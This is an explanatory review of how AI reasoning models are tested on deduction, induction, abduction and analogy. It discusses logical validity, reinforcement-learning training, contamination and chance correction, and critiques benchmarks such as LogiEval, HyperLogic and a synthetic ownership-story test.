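# How well AI reasoning models handle deduction, induction, abduction and analogy

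## The four kinds of inference and what it means to test them

An inference is a step from premises, which the reasoner already accepts, to a conclusion. Philosophers normally sort inferences into three kinds. Deduction draws a conclusion that must be true if the premises are, induction goes from observed cases to a general rule, and abduction goes from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. Analogy, which carries a pattern of relations from one case to another, is usually counted as a fourth kind, although some psychologists, including Gentner (2025) in *Analogy*, call it an inductive process. Since 2024, AI companies have been releasing large reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem in writing before they answer, and researchers have tested them on all four kinds of inference. The tests are very different, so interpreting the scores requires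 some understanding of what makes an answer right in each kind of inference and how a model could reach that answer without reasoning.

### One kitchen, four inferences

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives the example of someone who comes down in the morning to find dirty dishes, breadcrumbs and an empty milk carton in the kitchen of a shared house. With a few additions, the same example can also illustrate deduction, induction and analogy.

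| Kind | What the housemate starts from | What the housemate infers | How the conclusion could still be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Every carton on the top shelf is Ana's. The empty carton came from the top shelf. | The empty carton is Ana's. | It could not, if both premises are true. |
| Induction | On each of the last twelve Sundays the milk had run out by breakfast. | The milk always runs out by Sunday breakfast. | Next weekend everyone is away. |
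| Abduction | There are crumbs, a dirty plate and an empty carton on the table. | Somebody got up in the night for a snack. | A burglar stopped to eat. |
| Analogy | The house next door also has four tenants and one fridge. It had the same quarrels about milk, and names on the cartons ended them. | Names on the cartons will end the quarrels here. | The neighbours were merely forgetful, and the culprit here is not. |

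The kinds of inference are not as clearly separated as they are in the table. Suppose the housemate believes the rule about Sundays because a habit of baking on Saturday night would explain twelve empty cartons. That inference is abductive by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's criterion because it relies on an explanation, whereas induction appeals only to observed frequencies. Some philosophers treat all induction as a special case of abduction, and others do the reverse.

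This confusion also affects how models are tested. In *Wiring the 'Why'*, a survey of work on abduction in language models, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) cite one review that ranked abduction the easiest of the three classical kinds of inference for models, and another assessment in which models that were good at deduction struggled with abduction. They attribute the mixed results to researchers using the same word for quite different tasks.

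### Why only deduction guarantees its conclusion

An argument is valid when its conclusion cannot be false while its premises are true. Logicians make "cannot" exact with a definition that goes back to Alfred Tarski in 1936. The logical words ("all", "some", "not", "if") keep their meanings, while every other word can mean anything. A sentence X then follows from a set of sentences K if and only if no interpretation makes every sentence in K true and X false. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model-Theoretic Conceptions of Logical Consequence*, a sentence calling Beth both female and male is true if "Beth" names the number 2, "female" means even and "male" means prime.

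The deduction about the carton is valid because no reinterpretation of its terms makes the premises true and the conclusion false. If "carton on the top shelf" means "fish", "Ana's" means "able to fly" and "the empty carton" means "this salmon", the conclusion is false, but so is the premise that every fish can fly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* gives an example of an invalid argument: all swans observed so far have been white, Smoothy is a swan, so Smoothy is white. Smoothy could be black even if both premises are true, and one counterexample is enough to make an argument invalid. Validity doesn't depend on the facts about salmon or swans, which is why tests of deduction so often use syllogisms, short arguments using "all", "no" and "some", with deliberately odd contents.

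Deduction can guarantee its conclusion because the premises already contain everything the conclusion claims. New information can undo it only by showing that a premise was false. The other three kinds go beyond their premises, so new information can overturn their conclusions even when every premise stays true. If the housemate notices that somebody has forced the back window, the midnight snack stops being the best explanation, though the crumbs are still there. Salimi and colleagues report that Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher who coined the term "abduction", held that deduction proves that something must be, induction shows that something actually is, and abduction only suggests that something may be.

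Peirce's schema for abduction has the same modesty. In slightly modernised wording it runs:

1. Someone observes a surprising fact, C.
2. If A were true, C would be a matter of course.
3. So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

Line 3 justifies only a suspicion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* describes an objection by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Peirce held that new ideas come from abduction, but A already appears in line 2, so someone must have thought of it before the inference began. Thinking of a hypothesis and choosing among hypotheses are separate tasks, and tests of abduction may require either.

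The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives a comparable form for arguments from analogy. A source S resembles a target T in certain known respects, and S has a further feature Q, so T has Q or something like it. The similarity that matters is between the relations in S and those in T, so the argument about the house next door would be just as strong if that house had different tenants, a different fridge and oat milk.

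### Who decides the right answer

Once the tester has settled what the logical words mean, the definition of validity determines the answer to a deductive question, and a program can compute it. In induction, abduction and analogy, the premises allow several conclusions, so the answer key depends on a criterion that a person has chosen.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Efficiency to Adaptivity*, write such criteria into their definitions. For induction from examples (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, they define the answer as the rule h with the smallest C(h) among all rules that fit every example, where C is some measure of complexity. For abduction they take the hypothesis H with the highest probability p(H | O, B), given the observation O and background knowledge B, among those hypotheses that together with B entail O. Somebody has to supply C, and somebody has to supply p. (In their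 version p is the model's own estimate, which is no use to a tester who wants to mark the model's answer.)

A low score on a test of induction, abduction or analogy can mean that the model reasoned poorly, or that it and whoever wrote the answer key had different preferences. For example, the sequence 2, 4, 8 fits both doubling, which gives 16 next, and the rule n² − n + 2, which gives 14. Most people find doubling simpler, and a key that lists 16 reflects that preference, so a model that answers 14 is marked wrong even though it made no logical error. In a test of abduction, the true explanation may also be missing from the list of hypotheses, so that the best one listed is only "the best of a bad lot", in the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's phrase. For analogy, Gentner mentions an old puzzle, "horse is to donkey as wolf is to" what? People tend to choose "fox", and that seems to be the only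 reason to count it as the right answer.

### How reinforcement learning produces a reasoning model

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each based on the text so far. Developers usually turn it into a large reasoning model through reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts, each attempt earns a reward, and training makes highly rewarded attempts more likely. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), this process teaches the company's reasoning models to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes in a long chain of thought before they respond. The chain of thought is the text of those steps, and it does not necessarily reflect how the model computed its answer.

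*Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards as the dominant training method. In the loop described by *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the model receives a question whose answer the developers know, writes its reasoning between two markers, and puts its final answer in a box. A program extracts the boxed answer and gives a reward of 1 if it matches the known answer and 0 if it does not. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), training maximises the average reward minus β times a measure of how far the model has drifted from its starting point, where β sets the size of the penalty for drift.

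This only works where a program can check the answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions and games as such areas. Most of the success has been in mathematics and code, which are largely deductive, since the solution of an equation follows from the equation and the output of a program follows from its code and input. No program can certify an abductive conclusion, such as that a midnight snack best explains the crumbs. *SARL* (2026) calls this the "bottleneck of verifiability". Developers can partly avoid it by, for example, hiding a rule and rewarding the model for recovering it, though the model's answer is then judged only against the rule they hid.

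So there is some reason to expect reasoning models to do best at deduction, but it is a weak one because the reward depends only on the final answer. *PRIME* (2026) describes the resulting "lucky guess" problem, in which a model earns full reward for a correct answer that it reached by flawed logic. Conversely, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a model may solve a problem correctly but fail the comparison with the reference answer because it formatted its answer differently.

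### Contamination and chance

Two things can inflate a model's test score even if it does no reasoning. One is contamination, the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in the model's training data. A model trained on a question and its answer can reproduce the answer. When GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, did well on a battery of analogy problems, a key question for Gentner was whether it had just reproduced answers from its training data. Old and public tests are the most likely to be contaminated. To avoid this, researchers generate new questions with a program or alter familiar ones until a memorised answer would be wrong.

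The other is guessing. Blind guessing on a multiple-choice test with k options scores 1/k on average, so the chance level is 50% with two options and 20% with five. A crude correction is (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance), which puts guessing at 0 and a perfect score at 1. With this correction, 60% on a two-option test becomes 0.20 and 40% on a five-option test becomes 0.25, so the lower raw score is the better performance. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave people and language models two-option questions about everyday cause and effect. The people got 71% right, against 90% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and 87% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, both since overtaken. The corrected scores are 0.42, 0.80 and 0.74, which makes the human result look a good deal weaker. Comparing a model's deduction with its abduction requires this correction if the two tests offer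 different numbers of options.

### Four predictions about rule use

Critics often say that language models match patterns and do not reason. This claim is hard to test as stated, but it becomes easier to test if we identify where a system that applies rules would behave differently from one that relies on similarity to past examples.

A system that reasons purely by applying rules should give the same verdict on two arguments of the same form, even if one is about cartons and the other about salmon. People do not meet this standard. Studdiford and Lupyan asked whether something north of a person named Ali is still north after Ali turns around. The answer is yes, but participants were right 64% of the time when the landmark was distant, such as a city, and 58% when it was nearby, such as a painting. Many of the 46 language models in the study made mistakes on similar questions. Sensitivity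 to content is therefore evidence against pure rule use, but it does not show that a model reasons worse than people do. A single failure also does not prove that a model lacks an ability, since it may have an abstract competence that only some questions bring out.

A system that applies rules should lose only a little accuracy with each added step, as small errors accumulate. For example, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time, independently and with no chance to correct itself, completes ten steps without error 90% of the time and fifty steps 61% of the time. A much steeper fall would be evidence against rule use, especially if it begins where problems become longer than those in the training data.

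A system that reasons by following rules should also be able to apply unfamiliar rules when they are stated clearly. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) collects evidence that neural networks often fail to do this. In one study it cites, networks learned the mappings they were trained on but not rules that carried over to new combinations. In another, models that had learned "A is B" often failed to learn "B is A". Those experiments used networks older than today's reasoning models, so they are more useful for deciding what to test than for predicting the results.

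Finally, a model should reach right answers through sound steps. Checking this takes more work than marking answers alone, because it also means reading the chain of thought. Without this check, a model whose training rewarded lucky guesses could look excellent.

The four results need not agree. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning*, argue that the two are ends of a spectrum, and that a model's place on it depends on how much earlier text it needs to choose the next token. If the last few tokens are enough, the model can learn single steps and chain them into solutions it has never seen. If it needs a long stretch of text, it has to recognise the whole configuration at once, which is much closer to pattern recognition.

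Learning single steps takes surprisingly few examples. The researchers prove that for a task with E distinct steps, on average at most E/ε randomly drawn solutions are enough to contain every step needed for all but a fraction ε of the possible solutions. In experiments, small networks trained on as little as one in a hundred billion of the possible solution paths learned more than 95% of them, and networks trained on short paths could extend to much longer ones. When the researchers relabelled the tokens according to their position, which obscured the underlying structure without changing it, the networks needed far more examples because they had learned the steps only as they appeared on the surface.

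In another experiment, Nadgir and colleagues trained versions of a small language model to solve equations, including one that restated the current equation after every operation and one that never did. The version that restated the equation was more accurate, and when its answer was correct, its steps were more often correct too. But when the researchers replaced the next operation with a random one 30% of the time, a change that a careful solver can undo, this version solved only 190 problems, while the version that never restated the equation solved 428. Before this change, the version that never restated the equation had been no more accurate than a model that answered without reasoning. Its answers presumably never depended much on the steps it wrote, so changing those steps had little effect.

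## Question sets written by people: examinations and puzzles

Examinations are a convenient source of questions for testing models because examiners have been writing logic questions for people for decades and know how well candidates usually do on them. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models*, used examination questions to build LogiEval, a single test that covers all four kinds of inference. Its 6,235 questions come from admission tests for law and business schools, recruitment examinations for banks and the Chinese civil service, and several IQ and aptitude tests. The researchers collected them from public practice materials and kept each question in its original language, English or Chinese.

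The questions come in ten formats. More than half (3,402) are textual entailment questions, which ask whether a statement follows from a passage. The rest include syllogisms, puzzles about family relations, and "artificial language" questions, in which the candidate works out a code.

### Deduction in last place

The researchers tested seven reasoning models from early 2025, all since superseded: OpenAI's o4-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, xAI's Grok 3, DeepSeek-R1, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B and Qwen3-235B. The averages below weight each model equally.

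| Kind | Questions | Average score | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogy | 379 | 87% | 83%, 91% |
| Abduction | 961 | 84% | 77%, 88% |
| Induction | 1,214 | 82% | 79%, 86% |
| Deduction | 3,681 | 76% | 73%, 78% |

Six of the seven models did worst on deduction, while DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse on abduction. This order is surprising because reinforcement learning mostly rewards deductive work. Later tests with generated problems produced the opposite order.

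The raw scores may even overstate how well models handle deduction. LogiEval has 3,766 questions with three options but only 2,554 questions that aren't deductive, so at least 1,212 deductive questions have three options. Those are easier to guess than questions with four or five.

The models did especially badly on two formats that look purely deductive, scoring between 52% and 73% on syllogisms and between 58% and 75% on family relations. They scored between 87% and 96% on matching cases to definitions. But syllogisms and family relations make up only 6% of the test, and the deduction score mostly measures performance on textual entailment. Even if all the questions in those two formats count as deductive, leaving them out would raise the average for deduction by only about one point.

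The lowest syllogism scores, 52% for Grok 3 and 55% for o4-mini, were poor but well above chance, although Liu and colleagues call them "near-random". They describe the questions as having five options, so guessing would get 20%. After correction for chance, Grok 3's 52% comes to 0.40, where 0 is guessing and 1 is a perfect score.

### Figures that conflict

Several of the paper's other figures are inconsistent. DeepSeek-R1 has the best overall score, 81.4%, but weighting its scores by the number of questions of each kind gives 79.4%, and weighting them by format gives 82.4%. Weighting by kind also puts Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking first, at 80.6%. The format counts add up to 6,245, which is ten too many.

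The researchers also write that all seven models failed the same 18.3% of the questions. Any question that all seven failed must be one that the best model in its format got wrong, and those best models got only 14.5% of the test wrong in total. So the 18.3% can't be right if the scores by format are correct.

Discrepancies of this size are too small to explain an eleven-point gap between analogy and deduction, but they make the ranking of the models unreliable, because all seven overall scores are within three points of each other.

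The comparison with people is also weak. Liu and colleagues say that models consistently beat people at analysing arguments, but people got 85.2% of those questions right and DeepSeek-R1 got 81.2%. They also say that models solve problems people find hard and fail ones of medium difficulty. Their evidence is a short table with a sample of seven in each row. In one row, the models were right six times out of seven, compared with 18% of people. In another, the models were wrong all seven times, while 63% of people were right. Seven is also the number of models, so each row may be a single question. If so, the table shows that different questions are sometimes hard for models and for people, but it can't establish how difficulty for people relates to difficulty for models.

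### The hard subset

LogiEval-Hard is a set of 1,617 questions meant to challenge better models. To build it, the researchers gave each candidate question three times to a small reasoning model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, and kept those it usually got wrong. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking got 38% of the set right. It scored 53% on analogies, 46% on abductive questions and 36% each on inductive and deductive ones. On syllogisms it got 16 out of 100.

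The paper reports that every model scored below 40% on this subset, but it gives scores only for Gemini. It also says that Gemini failed 82.3% of the questions the small model had failed, although a score of 38% implies 62%. The text describes 32% of the subset as abductive, but the table lists 239 abductive questions out of 1,617, or 15%. Inductive questions make up 31%, so someone may have confused the two words.

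A score of 16% on five-option syllogisms is below the 20% expected from guessing, but with only 100 questions the difference could easily be bad luck. Luck is a less likely explanation for Gemini's 28% on 982 textual entailment questions, because guessing would very rarely score that far below 33% if each question has three options.

One explanation is that models learn from similar text and so may make the same systematic errors, such as treating a plausible statement as one that logically follows. If so, questions chosen because one model repeatedly fails them would be ones on which other models make the same errors.

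The other explanation is a faulty answer key. If the key is wrong, a model that reasons well will be marked wrong every time, so the selection procedure will nearly always pick that question. If 5% of LogiEval's answers were wrong, about 312 questions would be affected, and if the small model was marked wrong on all of them, they would make up 19% of the hard subset. Some syllogism answers also depend on a disputed convention about whether "all S are P" implies that any S exist. Gemini's score alone isn't enough to tell bad reasoning from a bad key, so somebody would have to check the questions by hand.

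### Who decides which kind a question is

Comparing the four kinds of reasoning also depends on sorting the questions correctly. The researchers used Qwen3-30B-A3B to propose a kind for each question, then three people reviewed each proposal and decided by majority. The researchers report an agreement of 0.72 among annotators, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. However, this figure may not measure agreement on the kind of reasoning at all, because the instructions reproduced in the paper are for judging whether a conclusion is valid, invalid or uncertain.

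One worked example in those instructions gives the premise "All birds fly" and the conclusion "Penguins fly", and marks the argument "invalid". That is correct if the argument doesn't include the premise that penguins are birds. An annotator who assumes that premise will see a valid argument with a false premise, "All birds fly", and could easily learn from the example to reject valid arguments whose conclusions are false.

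The error counts give a more direct reason to distrust the labels. On the full test, Gemini got 84% of the 1,214 inductive questions right, making about 194 errors. On the hard subset, it got 36% of 508 inductive questions right, making about 325 errors, although a subset can't contain more errors than the full test. Running the model again would change some answers, but is unlikely to change as many as 131, so the most likely explanation is that the labels changed between the two tables. If the hard subset's labels are the better ones, and the total of 1,214 is about right, Gemini scored at most 73% on induction, below its 78% on deduction. The evidence that these models find deduction harder than induction is therefore very weak. Analogy's lead is less vulnerable to this problem, but it is based on only 379 questions.

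### Newer models, same scores

In *From 0-Order Selection to 2-Order Judgment*, Liu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, on what is evidently the LogiEval collection, since it has the same number of questions and nearly the same list of examinations. Hanmeng Liu also led the LogiEval paper, with different colleagues. The twelve models scored from 78.5% to 83.0%, compared with 78.7% to 81.4% for the seven models of early 2025. The 2026 paper puts human performance at 84%.

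Two things look odd about these figures, which taken at face value mean that models barely improved at examination logic in a year of rapid progress. Claude Opus 4.6 got 79.06%, exactly what Claude 3.7 Sonnet got in the earlier paper. Also, ten of the twelve scores are whole or half percentages, which is what a sample of 200 questions would give but would be a strange coincidence with 6,235.

Results on the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), one of LogiEval's sources, also make a real plateau near 80% seem unlikely. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models the 77 questions of the April 2025 test, which was released after every model's training cutoff. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking got all of them right, DeepSeek-R1 missed one (99%) and QwQ-32B missed six (92%). DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B scored about the same, 98% and 93%, on 1,037 older questions that they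 could have seen in training, so memorisation doesn't seem to explain much of their performance.

In LogiEval, these two models scored 81% and 88% on argument analysis, the format closest to the LSAT's logical reasoning section. It seems likely that many of LogiEval's practice questions have wrong answer keys, or that the program that extracted the models' answers sometimes made mistakes, though the other examinations could instead be harder than the LSAT.

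Ku also switched off the written reasoning of two models. On the older questions, GPT-5's score fell from 98.8% to 95.5% and Claude Opus 4's from 97.9% to 95.4%. Claude's loss was almost entirely in logical reasoning rather than reading comprehension. Written reasoning therefore helps with the inferences, but a model can easily pass this examination without it.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes saturation from stagnation. A test is saturated when the best models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the test allows. It has stagnated when they are indistinguishable at a lower level, which may be due to a shared weakness, noise or a defect in the test. Without an audit of LogiEval's answer key, nobody can tell whether it is saturated or stagnated, because the highest score that correct reasoning could earn on it may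 be 100% or 85%.

Liu, Weng and colleagues also made 539 of the questions harder by combining their options. Test-takers must decide which compound claims are true, such as "II or III" or "neither I nor IV", instead of which of four statements follows. The best model got 38%, while 30 graduate volunteers averaged 80% on a sample of such questions. In 58% of their responses, the models stopped after finding one or two right options, even when they had recognised others in their reasoning.

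Stopping early looks like a real weakness. But the method treats every statement that doesn't follow from the passage as false, even though the passage may leave it undecided. If the passage leaves III undecided, "not III" doesn't follow either, and a model that correctly leaves it out loses the mark.

### Computing the answers instead of writing them

Other logic tests have stopped separating the best models too. In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) found that, of 52 tests used by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, 27 had been passed with scores above 80% by at least one company's models. Tests of commonsense and logical reasoning were among those that models had mostly solved. In *HyperLogic* (2026), Ming Zhang, Qiyuan Peng and colleagues at Fudan University and Tencent gave three strong models from that summer 200 questions from each of seven older logic tests. All three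 models scored between 97% and 100% on three of the tests. On five of the seven, the best and worst models were at most three percentage points apart, a difference that could be due to chance with 200 questions.

One of those five was FOLIO, a set of short human-written stories, each with a conclusion to mark as true, false or unknown. The three models scored between 84.5% and 86%. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, checked 275 FOLIO questions by hand and found that the answer key was wrong for 8.4% of them and that another 17.8% had ambiguous sentences. A score of 85% may therefore be close to the best that correct reasoning can get.

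FOLIO also supplies a translation of each story into formal logic, but 42.5% of these translations were wrong. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 51% on translating the questions when graded against the original translations and 74% when graded against the corrected ones.

*HyperLogic* is an attempt to write hard questions in ordinary language with a reliable answer key. Undergraduates who had taken logic courses wrote 228 short problems in Chinese. AI agents then rewrote the problems to add branches, distractions and sub-questions, but did not solve them. The resulting set has 195 problems with 922 sub-questions in total, and each problem has a background text of about 3,300 characters.

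Two other agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, independently translated each finished problem into code. For a problem about a work roster, the agent declares a variable for each person's shift and writes each rule as a constraint, and a program then finds all the rosters that satisfy every constraint. Li must work nights if Li does so in every such roster, and may work nights if Li does so in at least one. This applies the definition of validity to a finite list of cases. A human expert, helped by another agent, compared the translations with the text, and the researchers kept a problem only if both corrected translations gave the same answers.

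They then tested seven models without tools, three times each. A model gets credit for a problem only if it answers every sub-question correctly.

| Model | Whole problems right | Sub-questions right | Median reasoning length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77.6% | 92.6% | 22,300 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.2% | 88.9% | 16,100 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.9% | 81.6% | 24,300 |
| Grok 4.6 | 52.5% | 82.9% | 20,000 |
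| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.8% | 81.2% | 39,600 |
| GLM-5.3 | 45.6% | 67.2% | 52,700 |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 44.6% | 73.2% | 15,200 |

The strict scoring exaggerates the gap between second and third place. Claude Opus 5 leads Grok 4.6 by 16 points under strict scoring, but by only six when each sub-question is scored separately.

There is also a conflict of interest, because the two leading models translated the problems. Whenever both misread a text in the same way and the expert missed it, their misreading became the answer in the key. Shared misreadings were common before the audit, when both translations needed correction on 27% of the questions where they gave the same answer. The audit presumably caught most of these, and a few remaining errors wouldn't explain the whole lead, but a key from models outside the ranking would still be better.

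Across models, longer reasoning was not associated with better results. GLM-5.3 wrote more than three times as much as Claude Opus 5 but solved far fewer problems. In 99 of its 585 attempts, GLM-5.3 reached its output limit without giving a readable answer, which counted as a failure. GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro also tended to keep checking for an average of more than 6,000 tokens after writing out a complete answer.

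On the hardest third of the problems, Claude Opus 5 wrote a median of 73,400 tokens when it was right and 9,500 when it was wrong, which suggests that many of its failures came from stopping too soon. GLM-5.3, however, wrote slightly more when it was wrong.

The models' errors are consistent with this. Between 50% and 64% of each model's mistakes were in listing the possible cases. Every model except GPT-5.6 Sol left out valid cases, a basic deductive failure, at least twice as often as it included invalid ones. Misreading a rule accounted for 12% to 26% of mistakes. These shares are approximate because another model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, sorted the errors.

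The researchers also made 100 even harder problems, with too many cases to work through in writing. Without tools, no model solved more than 16% of them. When the models could write and run code, their scores rose to between 21% and 56%, and Claude Opus 5 scored highest. The code searches through the cases, but the model still has to turn the text into the right constraints.

All of these problems are deductive, so *HyperLogic* can't say whether LogiEval's ranking of the four kinds holds for newer models.

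### What an examination score measures

Examination questions have varied, natural wording, and they let us compare models with a standard people have to meet. The LSAT results are good evidence that reasoning models can analyse arguments in prose about as well as the best human candidates, including on questions the models have never seen.

It's hard to tell which ability produces a model's score on examinations and puzzles. *DivLogicEval* (2025) argues that examination questions often need common sense as well as logic, so a model may improve because it knows more about the world. Its own questions therefore have deliberately counterintuitive content. Popular puzzles have a similar problem. A model that has seen thousands of ordinary Sudoku grids may have memorised ways of solving them, so *HardcoreLogic* uses unusual variants of ten puzzle games.

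New questions can reduce the risk of contamination, but scores on them are hard to compare with scores on older tests. For *GLM-4.5* (2025), the developers wrote logic problems unlike those available online and had experts grade the answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with a score of 65.8, whereas Ku found that the same model got at least 96% on the LSAT. Some of that gap may exist because the new problems were less familiar, but they were also meant to be hard and were graded differently.

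LogiEval's questions are also all multiple choice, so its 84% for abduction measures choosing an explanation but not thinking of one. The same limit applies to induction questions that only require recognising a rule.

Examinations are weakest at comparing kinds of inference. LogiEval's analogies and deductions differ in subject matter, format and number of options, and probably in the quality of their answer keys. Any of these differences could produce an eleven-point gap. Examinations also normally include each question only once, in one wording. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a stricter standard that requires a model to solve equivalent versions of a problem and versions of several sizes. For example, a model that can work out the seating of five guests should also manage when the guests have different names or when there are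 seven of them.

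## The same models on several kinds of inference in one setting

If a test uses word pairs for analogy and long passages for deduction, a difference in scores may come from the material rather than the kind of inference. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) largely avoids this problem by drawing all four kinds of question from the same artificial stories. A program generates people, their family ties, their belongings and events involving those belongings, then writes everything out in English. It also keeps track of the facts in each story, so it can compute the answers.

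### One story, four questions

Every object in a story has an owner, a possessor and a condition, either intact or broken. Gifts, sales and exchanges change the owner and possessor together, loans and returns change only the possessor, and breaking or repairing an object changes only its condition. In the paper's worked example, an ivory chess piece goes through ten events:

1. Karen, who owns the piece, sells it to Charity.
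2. Charity lends it to Dustin, and Dustin returns it.
3. Charity breaks it, then exchanges it with Esther for an ebony cane.
4. Esther repairs it, breaks it again and gives it to Karen.
5. Karen repairs it and sells it to Eric.

Family facts are scattered among these events. Agnes is the sister of Charity, Charity is the father of Jacqueline, and Jacqueline is the mother of Andrea. The same three links lead from Edward through Cyril and Bella to Andrew. (The program hands out names without regard to gender.)

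| Kind | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | After all events, who possesses the chess piece? | Eric |
| Abduction | One event is missing from the story. What was it? | Charity exchanged the piece with Esther for the cane. |
| Induction | Bonnie is the sister of Pauline, Pauline is the father of Phyllis, and Phyllis is the mother of Antonio. What is Bonnie to Antonio? | Great-aunt |
| Analogy | Agnes is to Andrea as Edward is to whom? | Andrew |

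For the deductive question, the model goes through the events in order and updates the owner, possessor and condition after each one.

For the abductive question, the program deletes the exchange, and the model should work backwards from the end until it finds a gap. Esther needs a broken chess piece to make her first repair. But the last remaining event before that repair leaves the broken piece with Charity, so something must have moved it from Charity to Esther.

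The inductive question includes two examples, that Agnes is Andrea's great-aunt and that Edward is Andrew's. The model should infer that "sister, father, mother" gives "great-aunt" and apply this rule to Bonnie. For the analogy, it has to find the path from Agnes to Andrea and follow the same path from Edward.

Two of these questions are unusual examples of their kind. A model that knows English can answer the inductive question by deduction, without using the examples about great-aunts, because the sister of someone's mother's father is a great-aunt by definition. The abductive question is also close to deduction, since only seven types of event exist and the program removes exactly one fact. The model has to work out which fact is missing, but it hardly has to judge which of several explanations is best.

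### Depth, distractors and strict scoring

Zhu and colleagues vary the difficulty in two ways. Reasoning depth is the number of events that affect the object in question, from one to ten. "Environment complexity" is the amount of distracting material, on six levels. At the lowest level, a story follows one object and has five to eight people. At the highest, it follows five objects and has 18 to 25 people, and the same people handle several objects and swap one for another. The test has 80 stories for each of the 60 combinations of depth and complexity.

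A model gets credit only if both its answer and its written steps match the program's. For deduction, it must give the object's owner, possessor and condition at the start and after every event. For abduction, it must list the remaining events backwards, with the object's state before and after each one, and then the states on either side of the gap. A model that identifies the missing exchange but gets one of those states wrong scores nothing. Guessing therefore hardly helps, even on questions such as whether the object ends up broken or intact.

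### Abduction last, deduction not always first

The researchers tested 18 existing models and showed them three solved examples of the same kind and difficulty before each question. The three strongest models date from spring 2026, and their developers have since released newer versions.

| Model | Deduction | Induction | Analogy | Abduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 83.1% | 74.6% | 64.9% | 26.2% |
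| GPT-5.4 | 82.7% | 74.3% | 61.7% | 26.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 80.5% | 79.7% | 70.0% | 26.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61.5% | 61.4% | 52.2% | 13.5% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 60.7% | 58.1% | 58.5% | 9.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.9% | 20.1% | 30.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 14.5% | 68.9% | 47.7% | 9.2% |

All 18 models did worst on abduction. Only nine did best on deduction, and for GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, deduction's lead over induction was less than one point.

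Some of these scores seem to reflect formatting more than reasoning. Mixtral-8x22B came out in April 2024, before the first large reasoning models, yet it nearly matched DeepSeek-R1 on deduction. Qwen2.5-72B did worse on deduction than Qwen2.5-7B, which has a tenth as many parameters. The larger model is unlikely to be worse at tracking a chess piece, especially since it was far better at the kinship questions. More likely, it wrote its steps in a form that the marking program rejected.

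### Training a small model in the artificial world

Nobody outside the companies that make existing models knows exactly what those models were trained on, so Zhu and colleagues also trained one from scratch. It has 107 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It learned first from 3.2 million stories with at most four events per chain and little distraction, then by reinforcement learning on 220,000 questions, of which 140,000 were deductive, 60,000 abductive, 10,000 inductive and 10,000 analogical. The model made six attempts at each question, and each attempt received a reward of 0 for a wrong answer, 0.2 for a right answer, or 1 for a right answer with matching steps.

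The researchers trained 15 versions, each on questions from a different part of the grid of depths and distraction levels. Covering both dimensions worked best. One version that did so scored 5.5 and 7.2 percentage points higher overall than two that extended only one dimension. All of this advantage came from deduction, with no clear difference on abduction. Mixing all difficulties from the start also beat training in three stages from easy to hard, by 3.7 points when the stages added distraction and 6.1 when they added depth.

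Versions that gained more on deduction in a given part of the grid also tended to gain more on abduction there, with a correlation of 0.40. Induction and analogy were the other closely linked pair. These pairs may reflect knowledge of the subject as much as kinds of inference, because deduction and abduction both concern objects in these stories, while induction and analogy both concern families. The researchers do point out that abduction includes small deductive steps, so those two may also share a reasoning skill. Separating the two explanations would require asking deductive questions about families and inductive ones about objects.

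For deduction, induction and analogy, versions gained about 50% to 70% as much outside the region where they trained as inside it. For abduction, the average effect outside the region was a loss. Six of the ten versions tested showed a statistically significant loss, and none improved significantly.

Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the need to work backwards. A deductive solver applies the next event to the current state, whereas an abductive solver has to reconstruct the states around every event, compare each with its neighbour, and infer a missing event from the mismatch, with misleading states from other objects mixed in. The researchers relate this to the older finding that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A".

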